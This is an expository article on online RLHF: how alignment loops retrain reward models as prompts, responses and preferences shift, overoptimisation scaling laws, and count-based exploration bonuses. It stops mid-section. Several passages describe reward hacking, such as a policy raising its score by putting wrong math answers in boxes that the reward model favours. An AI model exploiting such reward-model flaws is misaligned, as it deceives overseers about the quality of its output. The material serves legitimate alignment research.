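# Updating reward models online with count-based exploration as the data distribution changes

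## What does an online alignment loop do, and which parts of it change?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about its answers. People, or a model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use those choices to train a second model that scores answers, then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. The method is appealing partly because judging two answers is often easier than writing a good one.

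The simplest version of the procedure runs once, but working systems seldom run it only once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as an ongoing process in which teams keep revising the preference data, the prompts and the reward models. An online alignment loop repeats by design. In each round, it samples new answers from the current model, has a person or a model compare them, updates the scores and trains the model again.

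An online alignment loop has to generate answers worth comparing and keep its scores accurate as the answers, the questions and perhaps people's preferences change. Count-based exploration is one way to find useful answers. It estimates how often similar answers have come up before and favours the rare ones. Researchers have mostly tested the parts of the loop separately, with count-based exploration in one paper and methods for retraining or discounting old data in others, so results for one part may not hold for the whole loop.

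### One round, step by step

A prompt, x, is whatever the user asks, and a response, y, is the model's full answer. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses to a prompt, so it can answer the same prompt in different ways. The labeller is whatever supplies the preference labels. The reward model assigns a single number, r(x, y), to a prompt and response. Developers usually build it from a copy of a language model by replacing the output layer with one that produces a score. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen model, usually the policy as it was before preference training, and training penalizes the policy for moving away from it.

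Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran a small version of the loop that is easy to follow:

1. The current policy, a model with 410 million parameters, writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A reward model with 7 billion parameters picks the better response in each pair. Its score, the gold score, stands in for what people truly prefer.
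3. A much smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, trains on the labelled pairs.
4. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusts the policy for 6,000 steps towards responses that the small reward model scores highly.

The next round begins with samples from the new policy. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds.

Other loops arrange the steps differently. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, start each round by training the reward model and add the new pairs to a growing pool. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, update both the reward model and the language model after every batch of 64 prompts. In theoretical work, a round can consist of a single comparison. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026)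 describes a loop that draws one prompt and two answers, then refits the reward model on all the data collected so far.

In each of these experiments, the labeller is a fixed scoring model rather than a person. This makes labels easy to obtain and gives a known right answer to measure against, but success then means agreement with that one model. People may disagree with the model and with each other, and their own views may change over time.

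### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison carries no number, so the loop needs a rule that connects scores to choices. All of these experiments rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing parameters that make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if they chose the lower-scoring one. The correction to the scores is larger in the second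 case.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to every score for one prompt does not change the predicted preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that it does not change the best policy either. Scores of 101 and 100 give the same predicted preference as 1 and 0, so comparing raw scores across prompts means little. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) adds a fixed calibration policy to its objective for this reason.

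A prediction near 50% can mean two things. The two responses may be equally good, so labellers will keep splitting evenly however many of them vote. Or the training data may have contained nothing like these responses, and a few dozen labels would settle the matter. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data would reduce, unlike noise in the labels. A single score can't distinguish the two, so several methods below add a separate counter or a set of models that can disagree.

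### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Pushing the policy towards the highest score, with no other constraint, invites trouble. As the policy trains, its responses move away from those in the labelled data, and the reward model ends up scoring text unlike anything it has trained on. Overoptimisation is training that raises the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. The usual restraint is a penalty in the training objective:

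maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Here it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The coefficient β sets the price of separation. Under this objective the best possible policy has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

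The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives a response a 1% chance, and its reward is 1 point higher than that of every alternative. The optimal policy raises that chance to only 2.7% with β = 1, but to 99.6% with β = 0.1. Z(x) is infeasible to compute in practice because it sums over every possible response, so PPO approaches the optimum by sampling.

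Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets around the sum. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward: a response scores well to the extent that training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model. Since Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, it cancels when the expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the policy alone, with y_w for the preferred response, y_l for the rejected one and σ(z) for 1/(1 + exp(−z)):

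−log σ(β · log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

With β = 0.1, a policy that has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of the other encodes a reward gap of about 0.14, or a 53% preference for the first. To encode a 73% preference, the ratio of the two probabilities has to change by a factor of about 22,000. In a long response, small changes to each token (the word fragments in which the model writes) can produce a factor that large, because the response's probability is the product of the probabilities of hundreds of tokens.

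The original DPO trains on a static dataset. When it is used in a loop, each step updates the reward and the policy together. COPO, the count-based method in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), works this way and adds a bonus for rarely seen responses. Combining the two updates may reduce performance. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from choices, which beat training on a fixed dataset but fell well short of their loop with an explicit reward model.

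### Collecting data once, or every round

The reason to collect data again is coverage, meaning how well the labelled data represent the responses that the policy may produce. A dataset generated by the starting model covers the responses that model tends to write. Bai and colleagues point out that the theory of learning from a fixed dataset requires uniform coverage of all prompts and responses, which no existing preference dataset comes close to providing.

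Asghari and colleagues compared four arrangements, using a 9-billion-parameter policy and a simulated labeller based on a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro:

- Offline: the starting policy supplies every pair, the reward model trains on all of them, and the policy trains against it.
- Periodic: after each 25,600 choices, both models go back to their starting parameters and train again on all the data so far, and the resulting policy supplies the next pairs.
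- Online: both models keep their parameters and take a small step after each batch of 64 choices.
- Information-directed: the same as online, except that an uncertainty estimate selects which pair the labeller compares.

All three alternatives did much better than offline training. The information-directed version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what offline training reached with 200,000, though the same simulator supplied the labels and judged the final win rates. The report's figure of a thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation from fitted curves.

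Both the online and information-directed versions draw sixteen responses per prompt, but they choose which pair to label differently. The online version samples passively, sending two responses to the labeller at random. The information-directed version explores deliberately. It uses a hundred small networks to predict the preference for every possible pair, and sends the pair on which their predictions vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a label on it would teach the reward model almost nothing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

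This way of selecting pairs can only choose among responses the policy already produces. Bai and colleagues give the extreme case of a policy that always writes the same answer, which adds no coverage however many rounds it runs. The problem is milder for less extreme policies, but if the best response has a one-in-a-million chance of being written, the labeller will probably never see it and the reward model will never be trained to score it highly. Li and colleagues cite a result by Xie and colleagues that the number of samples passive exploration needs can grow exponentially in 1/β. An exploration bonus is an extra term in the training objective that favours responses about which little is known, and so changes what the policy writes. COPO computes its bonus from a pseudo-count, an estimate of how often something similar has appeared.

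### Three kinds of shift

The probability of any labelled example is a product of three factors, with y standing for the pair of responses:

p(x) · π(y|x) · P(label | x, y)

Prompt shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of prompts people send. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) created a prompt shift by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles, with the same group of labellers for both.

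Response shift is a change in how the policy answers a given prompt, π(y|x). The same paper kept the prompts of one dataset and generated new responses to them, first with a Llama 3 model after ordinary instruction tuning and then with a version trained with repeated rounds of DPO. Under both kinds of shift, DPO's implicit reward predicted preferences less well than an explicit reward model did.

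Preference shift is a change in P(label | x, y), meaning the same pair of answers to the same prompt gets a different label than before. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) models this with a reward r(x, y, t) that depends on time, and holds the prompt distribution fixed. A model that ignores time will treat the change as noise. If a hundred labellers chose A last year and a hundred choose B today, the best static fit is a reward gap of zero, which matches neither group's preference. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise criticises both RLHF with a reward model and DPO for assuming that preferences do not change.

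A loop creates response shift by design, since each round of training is meant to change the answers. Prompt shift and preference shift mostly come from outside. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) models response shift and prompt shift but keeps the true reward fixed. Its reward model trains on ρ_label(x)·π_ref(y|x), where π_ref may be a mixture of earlier policies, but has to perform on ρ(x)·π_θ(y|x), the current prompts and the current policy. The experiments by Bai, Li, Wolf, Asghari and their respective colleagues expose the reward estimate only to response shift, because each takes its training prompts from a single pool and its labels from an unchanging model.

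### What a round updates, and what "refreshing" means

Four components can change from one round to the next: the policy, the reward model, the novelty counter (or another measure of uncertainty) and the labeller.

| Loop | Policy | Reward model | Counter or uncertainty estimate | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues (COPO) | Updated | Implicit in the policy | Small counting network, trained each round | Fixed |
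| Li and colleagues | Updated | Implicit in the policy | None; the bonus uses the policy's own probabilities | Fixed |
| Wolf and colleagues | Updated | Retrained each round from the same checkpoint | None | Fixed |
| Asghari and colleagues (information-directed) | Updated every batch | Updated every batch | Hundred-member ensemble, updated every batch | Fixed |

The reference model can also change. COPO replaces it with the newly trained policy at the end of each round. The policy and reference are then identical, so the implicit reward of every response returns to zero, and what the policy learned in earlier rounds remains only in the new reference.

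A change in the labeller column matters as much as a change in any other. If a company rewrites its labelling guidelines or swaps one scoring model for another, the reward model faces a preference shift even though no person's preferences have changed. Son and colleagues simulated drifting preferences by switching between two scoring models.

"Refreshing the reward model" covers several operations. Wolf and colleagues train a new one each round, which also means choosing which old labels to keep. Asghari and colleagues make small updates to the existing one. In *AERO* (2026), a group of reward models labels the easy pairs, and an outside oracle labels the pairs on which the group disagrees. Only the oracle's labels update the reward models, because training them on their own labels would gradually corrupt them. *MetaRM* (2024) collects no new labels. It retrains on the original preference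 data in a way that helps the reward model distinguish between the new policy's responses. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also starts from a reward model trained on older preferences, and keeps adapting it to the policy's latest responses during PPO.

Reusing old labels can help with response shift, but it cannot reveal a preference shift, because those labels were collected before the change. Detecting a preference shift requires a refresh in the stricter sense, which means fitting the reward model to labels collected since the last round. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that retraining narrows the gap between the reward model's data and the policy's responses, but also gives the policy a moving objective. Each reward model guides the policy, and the policy's responses become training data for the next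 reward model.

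## Why does a reward model become less accurate as its inputs change?

A reward model's training loss is an average over the responses in its dataset, so it can be low even when the scores for rare responses are badly wrong. Suppose a reward model ranks 99% of the old policy's pairs correctly, and the other 1% are all the pairs that include a weak answer padded with confident detail. If training changes the policy until 60% of its pairs include such an answer, and the reward model still misranks them all, it is wrong at least 60% of the time. In general, the new error can be as much as W times the old one, where W is the largest ratio of a pair's new probability to its old probability, which can be very large between two language models.

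Collecting more comparisons from the old policy does not remove the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare two sets of reward-model parameters. One set, θ_old, is the best possible fit to the old policy's responses given unlimited labels. The other, θ_new, is the best possible fit to the new policy's responses. By definition,

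loss on new responses(θ_old) ≥ loss on new responses(θ_new)

A reward model generally becomes less accurate as its inputs change because it is too simple to match people's preferences everywhere. Fitting it sacrifices accuracy on responses that are rare in the training data to gain accuracy on common ones. If some setting of the parameters reproduced the true reward exactly, unlimited labels would eliminate this loss of accuracy.

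### Why policy training finds the errors

Policy training does more damage than a random change in the responses would. It moves the policy towards high scores, and the reward model's overestimates collect among the high scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through a simple case. The score equals the true reward plus an independent error, both follow a normal distribution, and the error averages zero. For a response that scores s above the average,

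expected true gain = s · Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(error)]

If the reward model's errors vary as much as the true rewards, half of any apparent gain is error on average. For example, a response that scores 2 points above average has an expected true reward only 1 point above average.

Under these assumptions, true quality still rises whenever the score rises, but more slowly. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality rose and then fell, so real reward models must make more harmful errors than these assumptions allow. One possible error is rewarding a trait that was common in good answers in the training data but does not make an answer good. A policy can then score well with answers that have the trait but lack the quality.

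### Scaling laws for a single round

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation before 2022 but had not measured it carefully, partly because human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard to label 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They optimised against each smaller model without collecting new labels, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

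With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas describe the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between methods and depend on the reward model's size and data. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

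Gao and colleagues also found that reward models of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many labels improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same labels did not change it. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

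*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of a gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Training without an explicit reward model therefore does not avoid overoptimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, which the 2022 study had left unclear. In their theory the gain grows roughly as

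√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M random draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as M grows. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. The formula also implies that K should grow with log M: a smaller budget wastes labels, and a larger one invites overoptimisation.

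In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the gold score, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from its labels. A curve in √log M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score, although a plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward model about equally well. Aouad and colleagues selected among a fixed model's responses and did not train a policy. Their theory also assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on earlier labels. In a loop that explores, it does, so the slow logarithmic growth may not apply.

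### How much accuracy do reward models lose?

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model trained on English summaries by translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
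| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Random guessing is right 50% of the time, so translating the responses removed about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing, and translating the prompts removed about 9%. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

They also increased the shift gradually by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. At first, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. Once the responses were close to nonsense, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original data. A policy in training produces small shifts first, where the scores are wrong and the reward model's confidence gives no warning. However, translation and word scrambling only crudely approximate the effects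 of a policy update, and the experiment covered one fairly small model.

Accuracy falls further when several kinds of shift occur together. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on five others. A 2-billion-parameter explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback fell from 77.5% accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs to an average of 65.6% on the other datasets. DPO's implicit reward fell from 74.8% to 62.0%. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, whereas people labelled four of the five other datasets, so these drops combine the effects of prompt shift, response shift and a change of labeller.

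An explicit and an implicit reward model can differ in accuracy even when they share the same language model, data and loss. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this gap to the implicit model's greater dependence on exact wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response, and paraphrases tend to have similar representations. The implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one response can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. In tests on six language models, the implicit reward was less robust than the explicit one to paraphrasing and translation, but did as well or better when the inputs changed from general instructions to mathematics and code. COPO relies on the implicit reward, so changes in wording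 from one round to the next are a particular concern.

Explicit reward models are also sensitive to wording. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 changes that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. The accuracy of their own conventionally trained reward model fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points in each category.

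One reward model relied partly on formatting to judge answers to mathematics questions. In the original benchmark, every correct solution put its final answer in a typeset box, and every incorrect one put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. A policy trained against that reward model could raise its score by boxing its answers, whether or not they were correct. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores reduced the accuracy lost on altered inputs, from 20.7 to 15.8 points on reasoning questions, and also helped against types of changes it had not been trained on. However, it lowered accuracy on the unaltered chat questions by 3 points.

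### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

A developer choosing a reward model usually looks at its accuracy on a benchmark of labelled pairs, but the evidence is mixed on whether this accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two in a synthetic setting, and reward models with similar accuracy produced quite different policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) is more encouraging. It compared benchmark scores with human preferences between the trained policies and found that accuracy measures were the best predictors. It reports a correlation of 0.77 for its own benchmark, which leaves about 40% of the variation between policies unexplained.

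Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the reward model is used. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores predicted best-of-n performance well, but that high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF results. Best-of-n scores responses from a fixed policy, while PPO keeps changing the policy, so a benchmark built from other models' responses can't test the reward model on responses the policy will produce later in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly argues that accuracy matters on the training prompts and the current policy's outputs, so a benchmark that differs from them may be misleading.

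A reward model's accuracy under distribution shift seems to matter for the policy it trains when that accuracy is measured on the same task. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, two iterative training runs started from the same DPO policy, which beat GPT-4 in 10.1% of comparisons after a correction for length. Two more rounds with labels from the explicit reward model raised this to 13.9%, while labels from the less robust implicit reward model raised it to 11.1%.

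### How a loop can detect each shift

A loop can watch for trouble in several ways, and most of them need no labels.

| Signal | What the loop measures | New labels? | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | How far a new response's internal representation lies from those of labelled responses | No | Preference shift; prompt or response shifts that the representation does not record |
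| Energy score | Whether a pair's rewards are unusually low overall | No | Preference shift; many prompt shifts |
| Model disagreement | How much several reward models' predictions vary | No | Preference shift; prompt or response shifts on which the models share an error |
| Calibration on fresh labels | The gap between predicted and actual choices | Yes | Prompt or response shifts outside the labelled sample |

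The first three signals depend only on prompts and responses, so a preference shift leaves all of them unchanged.

To measure feature distance, a developer can take the reward model's last internal vector for each labelled response and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors. The distance of a new vector h is then √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)], which gives more weight to differences in directions where the labelled data varied little. Running the same calculation on prompts alone helps to separate prompt shift from response shift. A large distance shows that a response is unfamiliar, but the reward model may still score it correctly. The model can also give wrong scores to responses at a small distance. For example, wrong answers in typeset boxes would be close to the boxed answers in the training data, and several reward models trained on that data would probably all overrate them.

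LeVine and colleagues tested the energy score, which needs only the two rewards for a pair:

E = −log(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A higher value of E suggests less familiar text. In pairs of one original and one translated example, E was higher for the translated one 73% of the time when only the responses were translated, and 63% when only the prompts were. Guessing would give 50%, so E is a weak signal of unfamiliar text. This may be partly because the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the overall level of the rewards, which is what E measures.

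Fresh labels test this more directly. Suppose the reward model assigns an average probability of 88% to the responses it ranks higher in 200 pairs from the current policy, but labellers agree with its ranking on only 70% of the pairs. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, too small to explain the 18-point gap. The loop should check accuracy as well as calibration, because a model that assigns 50% to both responses in every pair can be perfectly calibrated but can't tell which response is better.

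Having labellers judge old pairs again can help identify the cause of the gap, because the prompts and responses are unchanged. If the new labels differ from the old ones by more than labellers' usual inconsistency, preferences or labelling guidelines have changed. If the labels stay about the same but the reward model is still less accurate on new pairs, the cause is more likely prompt shift or response shift. Averaging can hide a change confined to one topic or group of people, so both samples need enough examples from each topic and group.

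### Correcting for response shift without new labels

Some old comparisons resemble what the new policy writes more than others do. Importance weighting counts those more heavily when refitting the reward model. The right weight for a pair is its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the prompts and preferences have not changed, so those factors cancel and only the policies remain:

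w = [π_new(y_w|x) · π_new(y_l|x)] / [π_old(y_w|x) · π_old(y_l|x)]

With enough data, minimising the weighted loss gives the best fit to the new policy's responses, even though every labelled response came from the old policy. Prompt frequencies cancel out of the weights only if they stay the same. After a prompt shift, the weights would also need to include the ratio of new to old prompt frequencies, which developers seldom know. Weighting also cannot correct for a preference shift.

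The cost is variance. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Four comparisons with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. With weights of 8, 1, 1 and 1, it is 11²/67, or about 1.8, because one comparison has most of the weight. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows in proportion to the largest weight. One term of the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so increasing the largest weight from 1 to 10 would take 100 times as many comparisons to offset in that term.

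Language models produce weights far larger than 10. If a new policy makes each token in two 100-token responses 5% more probable, the pair's weight is about 17,000. Ackermann and colleagues therefore capped the weights at 10 and raised them to the power 0.001 in their main language-model experiments. After both steps, no pair could have a weight above about 1.002, and a pair that had become a thousand times less probable still had a weight of 0.993. This kept the effective sample size close to the full dataset but removed almost all of the correction.

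On Reddit summaries, with a gold reward model as judge, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with the method beat the reference summary 73.6% of the time, against 62.9% for ordinary PPO, averaged over three runs. The method retrained the reward model twice on the original labels, each time also making the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and added about 19% to the running time. In a separate single-run comparison, changing the KL reference alone raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore appeared without any reweighting. None of the comparisons retrained the reward model with equal weights, so they don't show how much of the remaining improvement came from the weights.

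The best evidence for weighting itself comes from a toy problem in which Ackermann and colleagues used the weights at full strength. The policy chose points on a plane with a bumpy reward surface, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. Under ordinary PPO, the true reward rose and then fell as the policy left the region the reward model had fitted. Refitting the reward model with weights made it accurate again near the current policy, and after three rounds of training the policy was close to optimal.

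The old data covered that small plane fairly well. A language model gives every response some probability, so the weights are always defined in theory, but a finite dataset may contain nothing like the new policy's answers. In that case, weighting can't supply the missing comparisons, and the loop has to collect labels on the unfamiliar responses.

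## How can a system count responses that never repeat?

To collect labels on unfamiliar responses, a system must measure how unfamiliar each response is. The simplest measure is a count of how often the response has come up. In problems small enough to list every option in a table, the standard exploration bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the system has tried the option.

The bonus takes this form because the error in an average shrinks at the same rate. Suppose each trial of an option returns its true reward plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. After N trials, the standard error of the average is 1/√N, which is 0.5 after four trials and 0.1 after a hundred. The average plus the bonus is therefore an optimistic but plausible estimate of the option's true reward.

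Suppose option A averages 0.7 over 100 trials and option B averages 0.5 over four. With the bonus, A scores 0.8 and B scores 1.0, so the system tries B. If B keeps averaging 0.5, its score falls below A's after eight more trials and the system returns to A. If B is the better option, its average may rise during those trials.

The same rate applies to comparisons. If labellers compare two responses N times and split about evenly, the standard error of the fitted reward gap is about 2/√N, or 0.2 after 100 comparisons. A count can therefore distinguish a pair that labellers have found equally good from a pair that nobody has judged, even if the reward model predicts 50% for both. This only works if every counted response is also labelled, because counting unlabelled responses makes their bonus too small.

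### Why exact counts fail for text

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Almost every response that a policy writes is therefore new and has a count of one. A bonus based on these counts is the same for almost every response, so it has almost no effect on which response the policy should prefer.

Exact counts also waste trials on rewordings, because each rewording gets its own counter. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, call this count fragmentation and calculate how many trials it wastes in a system that adds a bonus of √(2 log T / N) to each option's average, where N is the number of times the option has been tried and T is the total number of trials so far. The system keeps trying an option whose reward is Δ below the best one until the option's bonus shrinks to about Δ, which takes roughly 2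 log T / Δ² trials. With a gap of 0.2 and a million total trials, that is about 690 trials. Ten rewordings of that option take about 6,900 trials with separate counters, but only about 690 between them with a shared counter.

In the long run, m equivalent rewordings multiply the amount of exploration needed by m. The proof assumes that the system has a list of which options are equivalent and that equivalent options have exactly the same reward. A loop that trains on preferences has no such list, and people may prefer one wording to another.

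### Density models, hashing and random networks

Researchers faced the same problem in video games, where an agent may never see exactly the same screen twice, and they addressed it with the pseudo-count. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) reviews the main ways of computing one.

Bellemare and others proposed a method in 2016 that uses a density model, which assigns a probability to every input. Let ρ be the probability of an input before the model trains on it once more, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model behaved like a table of frequencies, the count would be

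N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For an input that makes up 3 of 100 observations, ρ is 0.03. After one more occurrence, ρ′ is 4/101, or about 0.0396, and the formula returns 3. The formula works only if the probabilities sum to 1, training on an input always raises its probability, and the model trains exactly once on each occurrence. The last condition rules out training in batches. Language models produce probabilities that sum to 1, but Bai and colleagues judged the method impractical for online RLHF.

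Hashing takes less computation. It gives each input a short code and counts how often each code appears. The codes are chosen so that similar inputs often share one, and the designer has to decide in advance which similarities they should preserve.

Random network distillation uses a network's prediction error in place of a count. It trains one network to copy the outputs of another, whose parameters are random and fixed. The error is large for unfamiliar inputs and falls as similar inputs recur. But how quickly it falls depends on the details of training, so a given error does not correspond to any particular number of visits.

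Lobel and colleagues checked the bonuses from a density model, random network distillation and their own coin-flipping network against true visit counts. An agent moved around a 42-by-42 grid for 100,000 steps, and each method received only images of the grid. The coin-flipping network's bonuses were close to 1/√N, where N is the true count. The density model gave about the same bonus to cells visited once and cells visited 25 times. Random network distillation followed the trend more closely, but its bonuses were widely scattered and fell too fast for frequently visited cells. Nobody can run quite the same check on language, because there is no true count of how often a policy has expressed an idea.

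### Counting with coin flips

The coin-flipping network turns counting into an ordinary prediction problem:

1. Each time a response appears, the system flips d coins and records each result as +1 or −1. A repeated response gets new flips every time.
2. A network learns to predict these d labels from the response's features, with squared error as the loss.
3. Coin flips are unpredictable, so the best the network can do for a response that has appeared N times is to output the average of its N labels.
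4. The system squares the d outputs and averages the squares, which gives an estimate of 1/N. The square root of that estimate is the bonus.

Step 4 works because random signs tend to cancel. Let c₁, …, c_N be the labels from one coin. The expected square of their average is

E[((c₁ + … + c_N)/N)²] = (1/N²) · (Σ E[cᵢ²] + Σ_{i≠j} E[cᵢcⱼ]) = N/N² = 1/N

Each cᵢ² equals 1, and each product of two different flips averages zero.

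For a response that has appeared four times, a single coin has these possible outcomes:

| Average of four flips | Square | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1 or +1 | 1 | 2/16 |
| −1/2 or +1/2 | 1/4 | 8/16 |
| 0 | 0 | 6/16 |

The expected square is 2/16 + (8/16)(1/4) = 1/4, so the ideal bonus is 1/2. But a single coin doesn't reliably yield that value. The square is 0 with probability 3/8, which would mean that the response had appeared infinitely often, and 1 with probability 1/8, which would mean that it had appeared once.

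Using more coins makes the estimate less variable. The variance of one coin's squared average is 2/N² − 2/N³, which is about 0.094 when N is 4, and averaging over d independent coins divides it by d. With the 20 coins that Lobel and colleagues used, the standard deviation at N = 4 falls from 0.31 to 0.07. For large N, the standard deviation with 20 coins stays at about 32% of the true value of 1/N, however often the response recurs. Using 200 coins would reduce it to about 10%.

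A list could count exact repeats, but a network can also count near-repeats because it gives similar outputs to similar features. If two paraphrases have nearly the same features, the network can't fit a separate average for each, so it learns one average over the labels of both. The pseudo-count of each paraphrase is then close to the sum of their separate counts.

The network's output may be close to zero for a response unlike anything in the training data, and a squared output near zero would give that new response a very high count. Lobel and colleagues therefore add the output of a second, frozen random network, scaled so that its squared output averages 1. An unfamiliar response then starts with a pseudo-count of about 1, and training gradually removes the random network's effect.

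They also found that when the counter trained on a small store of past observations, often-visited states dropped out of the store and eventually appeared new again. This forgetting is a fault if the old labels are still right, but some methods deliberately discount old counts in case preferences have changed.

### Counting directions instead of responses

Another way to share counts starts from the reward estimate itself. Describe each response by a list of numbers, its feature vector φ, and suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with unknown weights θ. Each observed reward reveals something about θ in the direction of φ. The following matrix adds up the observations:

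V = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

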